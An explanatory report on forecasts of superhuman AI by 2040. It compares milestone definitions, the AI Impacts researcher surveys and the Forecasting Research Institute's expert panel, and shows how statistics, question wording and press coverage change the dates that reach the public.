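# Forecasts of superhuman AI by 2040 and how confidently they are presented to the public

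## What a forecast of superhuman AI states

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers, AI companies, professional forecasters and online prediction communities have published estimates of its arrival date that range from 2027 to the next century.

Every forecast of superhuman AI has a milestone (exactly what AI must be able to do), a spread of probability over future years, and usually some conditions. Forecasters fill in these parts differently and then quote a single year. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace much of the apparent disagreement to differing definitions. Some of it is real, though, since they also find that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same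 data, often reach very different conclusions.

In November 2026, AI produced a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem in mathematics, though VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) adds that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. In the same month, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

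### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most familiar milestone and the least precise. It broadly means AI that can do most human cognitive work. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", but Sarma and colleagues point out that this leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make up "most". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI more precisely, as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

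The forecasting site Metaculus uses a different definition, with four conditions that include robotic abilities. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises this definition as both too strict and too lax. An AI could do most remote jobs but fail the robotics condition, or meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Nobody can score a claim about AGI without a definition of the term. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stated that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, notes that neither named a definition or a test.

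*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI researchers, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from such surveys, as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". Respondents were asked to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. The survey also asked about full automation of labour, which it defines with "every occupation" in place of "every task". The two milestones sound almost identical, but respondents gave HLMI even odds of arriving by 2047 and full automation of labour even odds by 2116.

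The term HLMI does not always refer to the same milestone either. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reports an earlier poll, used it for machines that can do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. That definition is much easier to meet because it covers most professions instead of every task, requires machines only to match people, and doesn't require them to be cheaper.

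The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has largely replaced the term AGI with narrower ones. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) as one at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To make this testable, the group specifies that a TED-AI placed in the present day, with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. The group defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a lead over the best humans twice as large as their lead over the median professional.

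| Milestone | What AI must do | Limit on cost | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | Most economically valuable work, at human level or above | None stated | Not specified |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Beat the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of the non-physical tasks in each such occupation | Five times human labour | Excluded |
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Every task, better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Included, since the wording is "every task" |
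| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation, better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Included, since the wording covers all occupations |
| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No price; any tenth of US remote jobs must run on half the country's AI computing power | Excluded |
| Superintelligence (AI Futures Project) | Far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | No price stated | Excluded |

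These milestones need not be reached in a fixed order. A superintelligence without robots could not wire a house, so it would fall short of HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it. A system that did every job perfectly but cost ten times the human wage would be neither HLMI nor AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's sense, though it might well be a TED-AI.

Forecasts also differ in which event they date. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. Productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after first adoption. The delay may be much shorter for software that companies can distribute over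 the internet. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months.

### A spread of probability over years

When a forecaster names a year for superhuman AI, that year usually summarizes a probability distribution, with some chance of arrival next year, some the year after, and so on, and perhaps some chance that it never arrives. Few people have a full distribution worked out, so researchers build one from a few answers. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to the three points, and averaged the curves across respondents.

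Several statistics can summarize the curve. A percentile is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival has a given chance, so the 10th percentile is the year by which that chance reaches 10%. The median is the 50th percentile, the year by which arrival is as likely as not. The mode is the most likely year. The mean is the average of all possible arrival years, weighted by probability.

The median, mode and mean of a symmetrical bell curve coincide. Forecasts of AI are rarely symmetrical, because the arrival date cannot be earlier than today but can be very late. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a median of mid-2032 for the Automated Coder, a lesser milestone than TED-AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes the Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than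 stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland's 10th percentile was mid-2027, five years before the median, and the 90th was 2085, more than fifty years after it. Lifland has since moved to earlier dates, but the lopsided shape is typical.

### One belief, three different years

An invented example shows how much the choice of statistic matters. Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster believes the wait for superhuman AI follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. The median wait is 7 years, and the spread parameter, σ (sigma), is 1. Moving one standard deviation above or below the median then multiplies or divides the wait by about 2.7.

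The standard formulas give the rest:

- Median = 7 years
- Mode = 7 × e^(−σ²) = 7 ÷ 2.718 ≈ 2.6 years
- Mean = 7 × e^(σ²/2) = 7 × 1.649 ≈ 11.5 years

The end of 2040 is about 14.1 years away. The natural logarithm of 14.1 ÷ 7 is 0.70, so that date lies 0.70 standard deviations above the median. On a bell curve, that corresponds to about a 76% chance of arrival by then.

| Point on the curve | Wait from December 2026 | Date | Chance of arrival by then |
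|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1.9 years | Late 2028 | 10% |
| Mode | 2.6 years | Mid-2029 | 16% |
| Median | 7 years | End of 2033 | 50% |
| Mean | 11.5 years | Mid-2038 | 69% |
| Test date | 14.1 years | End of 2040 | 76% |
| 90th percentile | 25.2 years | Early 2052 | 90% |

A newspaper could correctly report this forecast as "most likely in 2029", "even odds by the end of 2033" or "expected in 2038". The first is the easiest to misread, because 2029 is the most likely single year, but the forecaster gives it only about a 9% chance and thinks superhuman AI is far more likely to arrive later.

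Mixing the statistics can also make forecasters appear to have changed their minds when they haven't, or exaggerate a real change. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project objected that the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers had compared its old modal year with a new model's output at median settings.

A forecaster's median date can move later even if their original belief hasn't changed. If two years pass without superhuman AI, the forecaster in the example must rule out those years and spread their probability over the remaining ones. This moves the median from the end of 2033 to about the end of 2034, or about six months later for each year that passes.

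### Conditions and calibration

A conditional forecast applies only if its assumptions hold. The HLMI date of 2047, for instance, assumes that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world working without AI. In the same article, they call for such a slowdown. If governments or companies followed that advice and no such AI arrived in 2027, the forecast would not have been wrong.

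Some forecasts give a date on the condition that the event happens at all. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, with AGI defined as more than half of the panel agreeing that it exists. Supposing that it does happen, the experts gave a median year of 2050. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance implied by a median gives a chance of roughly 40% by 2050, so the date of even odds is later. This is approximate because the panel's medians for the two questions need not come from the same people.

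Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them happen. A single outcome can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If 2041 began without superhuman AI, the invented forecast of 76% would still have given that outcome about one chance in four. Judging calibration takes many forecasts whose outcomes are known, and Sarma and colleagues find that AGI forecasting lacks them. Superforecasters have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, but mostly on near-term political and economic events. 80,000 Hours cautions that this skill may not carry over to radically new events decades away.

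### Why 2040 is a useful test date

Most company forecasts fall well before the end of 2040, while the medians of many expert surveys fall after it. In 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI, meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Anthropic had predicted what it calls powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* rated that prediction about 6% likely. The later survey medians include 2047 for HLMI and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 for AGI. The Metaculus median was 2033 in February 2026, between the two groups.

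The company heads' forecasts fall at least a decade before 2040. But a forecast with a median later than 2040 still allows for arrival by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a 25% chance that AGI arrives by 2039, assuming it arrives this century. They put the chance of it arriving this century at 80%, so the overall chance of arrival by 2039 is about one in five.

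## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

The date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence comes from a series of surveys that AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run since 2016. Each round asks people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals when AI will reach human-level abilities, how fast progress will be, and how good or bad the consequences may be. The four rounds so far drew answers from 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

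AI Impacts sent out its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Most discussion still relies on the previous round, from 2023. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues described that round as the most recent large survey and took their dates for HLMI and full automation of labour from it. Researchers answered it in October 2023, so those dates are evidence of what the field believed then.

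For the 2016 and 2022 surveys, Grace's team invited authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It wrote to everyone from the six venues whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people.

### How the dates moved

| Round | Respondents | Venues | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation |
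|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 6 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved only two years earlier. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* nevertheless described the timeline as "about eight years shorter" than in 2016. That figure refers to the wait from each survey to HLMI, which fell from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys. When AI Impacts summarised the 2023 results, it put the change in the date between 2016 and 2022 at about one year.

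*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from outside the series, which 296 researchers answered in 2019. Some of them had also taken part in 2016. Those who were new to the survey gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, which was not significantly different from the 2016 result.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is the obvious explanation, but the 2023 survey also invited researchers from six venues instead of two, which could account for some of the change. Forecasts for narrower milestones also moved earlier. The 2023 respondents expected the job of AI researcher to be fully automated about 25 years sooner than the 2022 respondents had. They expected AI to be able to write a *New York Times* bestseller around 2030, less than half as long a wait as the 2022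 respondents had predicted.

The forecast date for full automation has been much less stable, moving 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier in 2023. The unprocessed answers show a steadier trend. The appendix to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in 2016 expected a 10% chance of full automation after 50 years, a 50% chance after 100 and a 90% chance after 200. In 2023 the corresponding answers were 40, 70 and 100 years.

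### From three answers to one date

Grace's team calculated the year 2047 from thousands of answers to differently worded questions. It is not the typical answer of any group of respondents.

The team randomly assigned respondents to a question about either HLMI or full automation. Half of each group estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probability framing). The other half estimated the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 years for full automation (the fixed-year framing).

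Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis that AI Impacts published, lists the median answers from 2023 before any processing:

| Milestone | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10 years, 20 years and the longest period |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10%, 30% and 50% (40 years) |
| Full automation of labour | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0%, 2% and 10% (50 years) |

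The wording of the question alone moves the median forecast for HLMI by about two decades. Researchers asked to name a year put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, in 2043. Those asked to name a probability gave only a 30% chance by then, and reached 50% at 40 years.

The wording of the question also affects forecasts about single occupations. For retail salespeople, the median respondent asked for a probability gave a 50% chance of automation by 2043, while about 85% of those asked for a year gave an earlier one. In every round of the AI Impacts survey, forecasts are later when respondents are given years and asked for probabilities. Grace's team uses both wordings and combines the answers so that neither wording alone determines the result.

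To combine respondents' forecasts, the team fits a smooth curve, the gamma distribution, to each person's three answers. The distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but generally not three. The fitting procedure picks the curve with the smallest squared errors in probability, which sometimes means matching two answers and ignoring the third. Adamczewski shows one respondent who thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, while the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. The fit reduced the chance that the event would not happen by then from one in ten to one in five thousand.

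More than 15% of the fits were very poor in this way. When Adamczewski replaced them with curves that pass through all three points, the combined result hardly changed. The poor fits misrepresent some individuals but do not explain the combined result of 2047.

The method of averaging has a larger effect. For each year, Grace's team averages the probabilities from all the fitted curves. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Averaging the years instead would not work, because a few people gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

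Averaging probabilities avoids that problem, but a minority with strong views can still shift the result considerably. The median probability given for full automation within 20 years was 2%, while the mean was 12%, because most respondents considered it close to impossible and a small group thought it fairly likely. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski finds one cluster of answers near zero and another near certainty, so an average that falls between them reflects the views of few respondents.

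Adamczewski prefers the median of the curves to the mean. The median gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean, and chose it partly because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years.

Readers can also mistake a precise average for agreement among researchers. Earlier charts showed a narrow 95% confidence band around the main curve, which covers the uncertainty in the average due to the limited sample. A band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would fill almost the whole chart. When Adamczewski combines the answers on HLMI and full automation, a quarter of respondents give less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter give more than 60%.

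### Every task against every occupation

The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation is larger than any difference caused by the choice of curve or average. In 2023 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

These dates are in the wrong order. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job. Full automation should therefore be feasible no later than HLMI, but the forecast for it is 69 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But they were assigned at random, which should have made the two groups alike, so the difference must come from something about the questions.

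Grace and colleagues offer several possible causes and don't settle on one:

- Only the HLMI questions tell respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. People answering about full automation may have allowed for wars or other disasters.
- The full automation group first answered questions about particular occupations, which included surgeon and AI researcher. Thinking about a hard job in detail may have made the automation of all jobs seem further off.
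- Respondents may have taken "tasks" to mean mental work and "occupations" to include physical work, which would add the time needed for capable robots.
- Some may have estimated when employers would actually replace workers, although the question told them to "think feasibility, not adoption".

The disruption clause seems unlikely to explain much of the difference, because respondents would have had to notice it and expect a catastrophe large enough to delay AI by decades. It is more plausible that they confused feasibility with adoption, since even specialists make that mistake. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe full automation as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question expressly excludes deployment. Researchers could learn more by putting both questions to the same people and asking them to explain any difference between their answers.

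The late date of 2116 also depends on extrapolation. The survey asked some respondents for the probability of full automation within set periods, the longest of which was 50 years and ended in 2073. Their median answer for 2073 was 10%. The analysis inferred their views about later years from a fitted gamma curve, which always climbs to 100% eventually, even for someone who thinks full automation will never happen.

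Adamczewski treats the two milestones as two wordings of one question and combines them with equal weight. The combined forecast, using the median instead of the mean, is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The argument for combining them is that the public will remember only one number, and two separate results let people choose the one they like. However, the combined date may not describe anything meaningful. If half the respondents were thinking of mental work and the other half of all work, including plumbing, 2073 is a compromise between answers to different questions. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in combining the milestones, but very high confidence that any presentation should show how widely the researchers disagreed.

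### The chance by 2040

The published dates allow a rough estimate of the probability that the 2023 respondents, taken together, gave to each milestone by 2040. The calculation below is this report's own arithmetic and not a result of the survey. It uses a Weibull curve, a standard formula for waiting times:

P(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here t is the number of years since 2023, λ (lambda) sets the length of the wait, and k determines whether the yearly chance rises or falls over time. Two known points determine λ and k.

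- HLMI has a 10% chance after 4 years and a 50% chance after 24. This gives k ≈ 1.05 and λ ≈ 34. After 17 years, in 2040, the chance is about 38%.
- Full automation has a 10% chance after 14 years and a 50% chance after 93. This gives k ≈ 0.99 and λ ≈ 134. In 2040 the chance is about 12%.

Since k is close to 1 in both cases, the yearly chance is almost constant, at about 3% for HLMI and 0.7% for full automation.

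According to Adamczewski's reanalysis, the original team's curves reach 20% in 2031 for HLMI and in 2051 for full automation, close to the Weibull curves' 2031 and 2053. Drawing straight lines between the published points gives 37% and 12% for 2040, and counting from 2024 instead of 2023 gives 39% and 12%. The choice of curve therefore matters little for 2040, although it would matter a great deal for dates late in the century.

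| Treatment of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | About 38% |
| Full automation, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | About 12% |
| Both combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | Below 20% |

The table uses Adamczewski's dates, so it gives 2110 for even odds of full automation, while Grace and colleagues report 2116. The 80% date is as late as 2843 because the forecasts are averaged. A minority of respondents gave full automation very little chance even in the distant future, and their answers keep the mean below 80% for centuries.

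All three treatments put the chance of superhuman AI by 2040 below 50%, but a one in eight chance would justify quite different plans from a chance of nearly two in five. Both milestones include physical labour, so neither quite matches the question of cognitive work. The 38% figure is more relevant if respondents thought mainly of mental tasks when they answered about HLMI, but nobody has established that they did.

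### Objections to the survey and Grace's replies

In October 2025 Grace answered the main criticisms of the series in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, using the 2023 round as the example.

A common complaint is that only 15% of the people contacted took part. Grace calls this typical or high for a survey of its kind. A 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but rates tended to be lower when more people were invited, and its results imply a rate of about 10% for a list of more than 20,000 people. O'Donovan and colleagues recruited AI researchers in a similar way for their survey and got a response rate of 4%.

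A low response rate biases the results only if the people who answered differ from those who didn't. Researchers who worry about AI, or who expect it soon, might be more willing to take part. Grace's team tried to limit this by writing to each author individually, paying respondents, sending reminders and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the final page. The software assigned many of the questions at random to between 5% and 50% of the sample, and some critics mistook the missing answers for skipped questions.

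The team also looked up details of people who had not responded. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate, but they made up only about a tenth of the population. People who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate, and those who responded expected HLMI earlier than other respondents did. Correcting for their lower participation would make the forecast date earlier, whereas most critics suspect that correcting for non-response would make it later.

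Grace's strongest evidence against self-selection comes from the question about extinction. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median was the same among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts for the subject can't have produced it. This is a good reply to doubts about the extinction figure, but it doesn't settle whether people who expect HLMI early were more willing to answer the survey. The demographic comparison is more useful evidence about the dates.

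Critics have also suggested that the survey might favour the views of its funders. Grace replies that money for this work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone. The team spends much of the money on paying respondents about $50 each, to reduce bias. Grace argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it out of obligation to the donor. Outsiders can't verify the team's motives, but AI Impacts has released anonymised data, and Adamczewski's code is open, so others can rerun the 2023 analysis with their own assumptions.

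The objection that AI researchers have no particular skill at forecasting is harder to answer, and Grace largely accepts it. The FAQ lists "inconsistent and unreliable" predictions as the first of the survey's serious limitations and recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates. The spread of answers supports that advice. Among respondents asked to name a year for even odds of HLMI, about one in seven said seven years or less, and about one in seven said fifty years or more. Grace notes that with so much disagreement, individual respondents must be fairly inaccurate on average, although their combined judgement could still be good.

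The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI Impacts Survey*, criticizes the probabilities respondents gave for what AI systems would be able to do by 2043. He calls them "not even close to a consistent set of probability distributions", because some of the events imply others. He also finds it absurd that respondents gave only about a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI. He argues that a machine that does everything better than people, with a completely different design, is unlikely to be only slightly better.

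People who rarely work with probabilities may also be imprecise about small ones. Grace discusses a 2023 study in which participants saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then estimated extinction risk in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower. Grace doubts that the effect is general, because researchers have seen it only once, and points out that someone who means 0.0001% would more naturally type 0% or 1% than 5%. This problem would affect the 10% dates in the timing questions more than the 50% dates.

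Grace defends the survey on two grounds, neither of which depends on the dates being accurate. Governments already make decisions that assume something about the future of AI, and the estimates of thousands of informed people may be better than the unstated guesses of a few officials. The answers also disproved the once-common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about it. These are reasonable arguments for using the survey to learn what researchers think, but much weaker ones for planning around 2047.

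### How the press reported 2047

The surveys have had a large audience from the start. According to Grace, the 2016 paper was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. Most of that audience has heard of only one milestone, HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 scholarly works that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for either HLMI or full automation. Six of them gave only the HLMI date, and the other gave both.

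AI Impacts contributed to this habit. Its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* led with the HLMI date and said in brackets that it was "biasedly" leaving out full automation, which had produced "strikingly later estimates" in 2016. Readers who saw only the headline figure would not have known that, in the 2022 survey, another wording of almost the same question produced an estimate more than a century later.

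When the 2023 results came out, VentureBeat ran a headline about a 50% chance that AI beats humans at all tasks in 20 years, although the survey's 50% date for HLMI, 2047, was then 23 years away. The article included the 10% date for HLMI, 2027, and the condition that science continues undisrupted. For full automation, it quoted the 10% date, 2037. Placing that date beside the 50% date for HLMI makes full automation look like the nearer event.

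Two years later, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the same survey, and its results made news again. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* presented the poll as released that month, although the researchers had answered it in October 2023. "Human-level" also understates the milestone, since HLMI requires machines to do every task better than people and at lower cost. "Could arrive by 2047" understates the forecast, because respondents gave even odds of HLMI by that year and considered it possible as early as 2027.

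DailyAI kept more of the detail than either, reporting both 50% dates and the condition that science continues undisrupted. However, it applied that condition to both dates, although only the HLMI questions had included it. It also wrote of "the automation of all human jobs by 2116", but the survey had asked when machines could do those jobs, not when they would.

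## The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. The institute puts new questions to the same panel about once a month, whereas AI Impacts usually waits a year or more between its surveys of people who publish AI research. The panel includes economists, company staff and policy researchers as well as computer scientists, and the institute compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters and the general public.

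### Who is on the panel

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they looked for the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. In the first three surveys, 339 experts took part at least once.

| Group | Members | How the institute found them | Pay per survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | Highly cited AI authors of different ages, and authors of top-rated conference papers | $167 |
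| AI industry staff | 76 | Contributors to leading models, and employees of heavily funded AI companies | $167 |
| Economists | 68 | Highly cited authors on AI and technology, members of a US panel of economists, and people who attend conferences on the economics of AI | $167 |
| Policy researchers | 119 | Research staff at organisations prominent in AI policy | $167 |
| Superforecasters | 60 | A list kept by the company Good Judgment | $83 |
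| General public | 1,400 | Mostly people who had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies | $8 |

Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The others did very well on a public forecasting site.

Each survey has five or six questions, and panellists also explain their answers in writing. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spends 90. The institute awards prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules that reward people for giving their honest estimates. Because it can't score forecasts about 2050 any time soon, it plans to check whether the people who are most accurate about the next few years also have distinctive views about later decades. Early signs suggest that forecasters underestimate AI progress. The institute's *What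 Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert underestimated progress on a coding benchmark, and Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) found that both AI experts and superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred.

Participation is low, as one would expect for a monthly commitment. Murphy and colleagues count 280 participants from 4,013 candidates, or about 7%, compared with 15% for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Participants also differed from those invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about advanced AI is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18%. The institute gives some answers more weight than others to correct for these differences, and Murphy and colleagues found that this barely changed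 the results. But weighting can only correct for characteristics the institute has measured. It would not help if, among people of the same age and profession, those who expect AI to advance quickly were keener to join.

The panel has also become smaller. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts and 1,022 members of the public. For Wave 8, in spring 2026, AIMultiple reports 205 experts, 52 superforecasters and 601 members of the public. The first two figures may be slightly low, because they total 257, while the institute says that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first wave and the eighth.

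### The chance of AGI by 2039

Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and produced the AGI forecast described earlier. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median year of 2050 if that happens. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the same probability for superforecasters, with a median year of 2047.

A headline that gives only the year 2050 leaves out the one-in-five chance that the panel never agrees on AGI this century. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% puts that chance back in:

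| Year | Chance by then if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Because 62.5% is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, this happens in about 2057 or 2058. A similar estimate for the end of 2040 gives about 22%.

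These results are approximate, since the two medians may come from different people. An invented panel of three shows how much this can matter:

| Panellist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2039 if it arrives | Overall chance by 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| B | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| C | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |

Multiplying the median answers, 80% and 25%, gives 20%. Multiplying each person's two answers first gives three overall chances, with a median of 15% and a mean of 23.5%. Anyone who has the individual answers can use this second method and choose how to combine the results.

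About half of the experts gave AGI no more than a 25% chance of arriving before 2039, even supposing that it arrives this century. This conclusion doesn't depend on the multiplication. The median year by which experts saw a 25% chance of AGI was 2039, so about half of them named that year or a later one.

The range from 2039 to 2065 is also narrower than the range of opinion on the panel, because it describes a typical expert's uncertainty and leaves out disagreement between experts. Across the questions in the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. For example, the median expert's middle range for the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030 was 9% to 28%. Pooling everyone's forecasts widened the range to 7% to 35%.

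The 22% chance by 2040 falls between the estimates of about 38% for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 12% for full automation of labour derived from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. One might have expected it to be higher than both, because the LEAP experts answered two and a half years later and their milestone leaves out physical work. One possible reason it is lower than the HLMI estimate is that the AI Impacts figures are averages, which a minority expecting AI very soon can raise, while the LEAP figures are medians. The institute's milestone also requires a commercial product and the agreement of most of the panel, both of which could come well after the first system that meets the technical standard.

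### Two definitions of AGI

The institute's article on Wave 8 defines AGI in two ways. The main text repeats the earlier definition, which sets the bar at the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation and limits the cost. A footnote instead dates AGI to the first year in which a commercial product outperforms the best humans at the great majority of non-physical work tasks.

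The footnote's definition is stricter about skill, because the system must beat the best people instead of the 90th percentile. It is looser in that it sets no limit on cost and allows the system to fail at a few whole occupations. The difference could therefore move the date in either direction. The article ties the 80% forecast to the definition in the main text, so that definition is safer to quote.

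The institute has published two further waves since then. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers catastrophes, cybercrime and authoritarian government. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers possible benefits, using answers panellists gave in June and July 2026. Neither article gives a new date for AGI, so the date of 2050 still reflects what experts thought in the spring, before the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. In 2025 the median expert had given only a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis.

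### How large an effect by 2040

The institute has asked panellists about the overall impact of AI twice, so their answers can be compared to see whether they have changed their minds. It used the Technological Richter Scale, which the American forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 marks a new epoch, comparable to the rise of humans.

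In summer 2025 the experts gave, on average, a 63% chance that AI would reach at least Level 8 by 2040, including a 32% chance of at least Level 9. By spring 2026 these figures had risen to 70% and 35%. Some of the change could be due to people leaving the panel, so the comparison of people who answered both times is better evidence:

| Group | Average level expected, summer 2025 | Average level expected, spring 2026 |
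|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

About 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than a level and 11% lowered it by more than a level. Superforecasters changed the most. Their most common choice for the most likely outcome went from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

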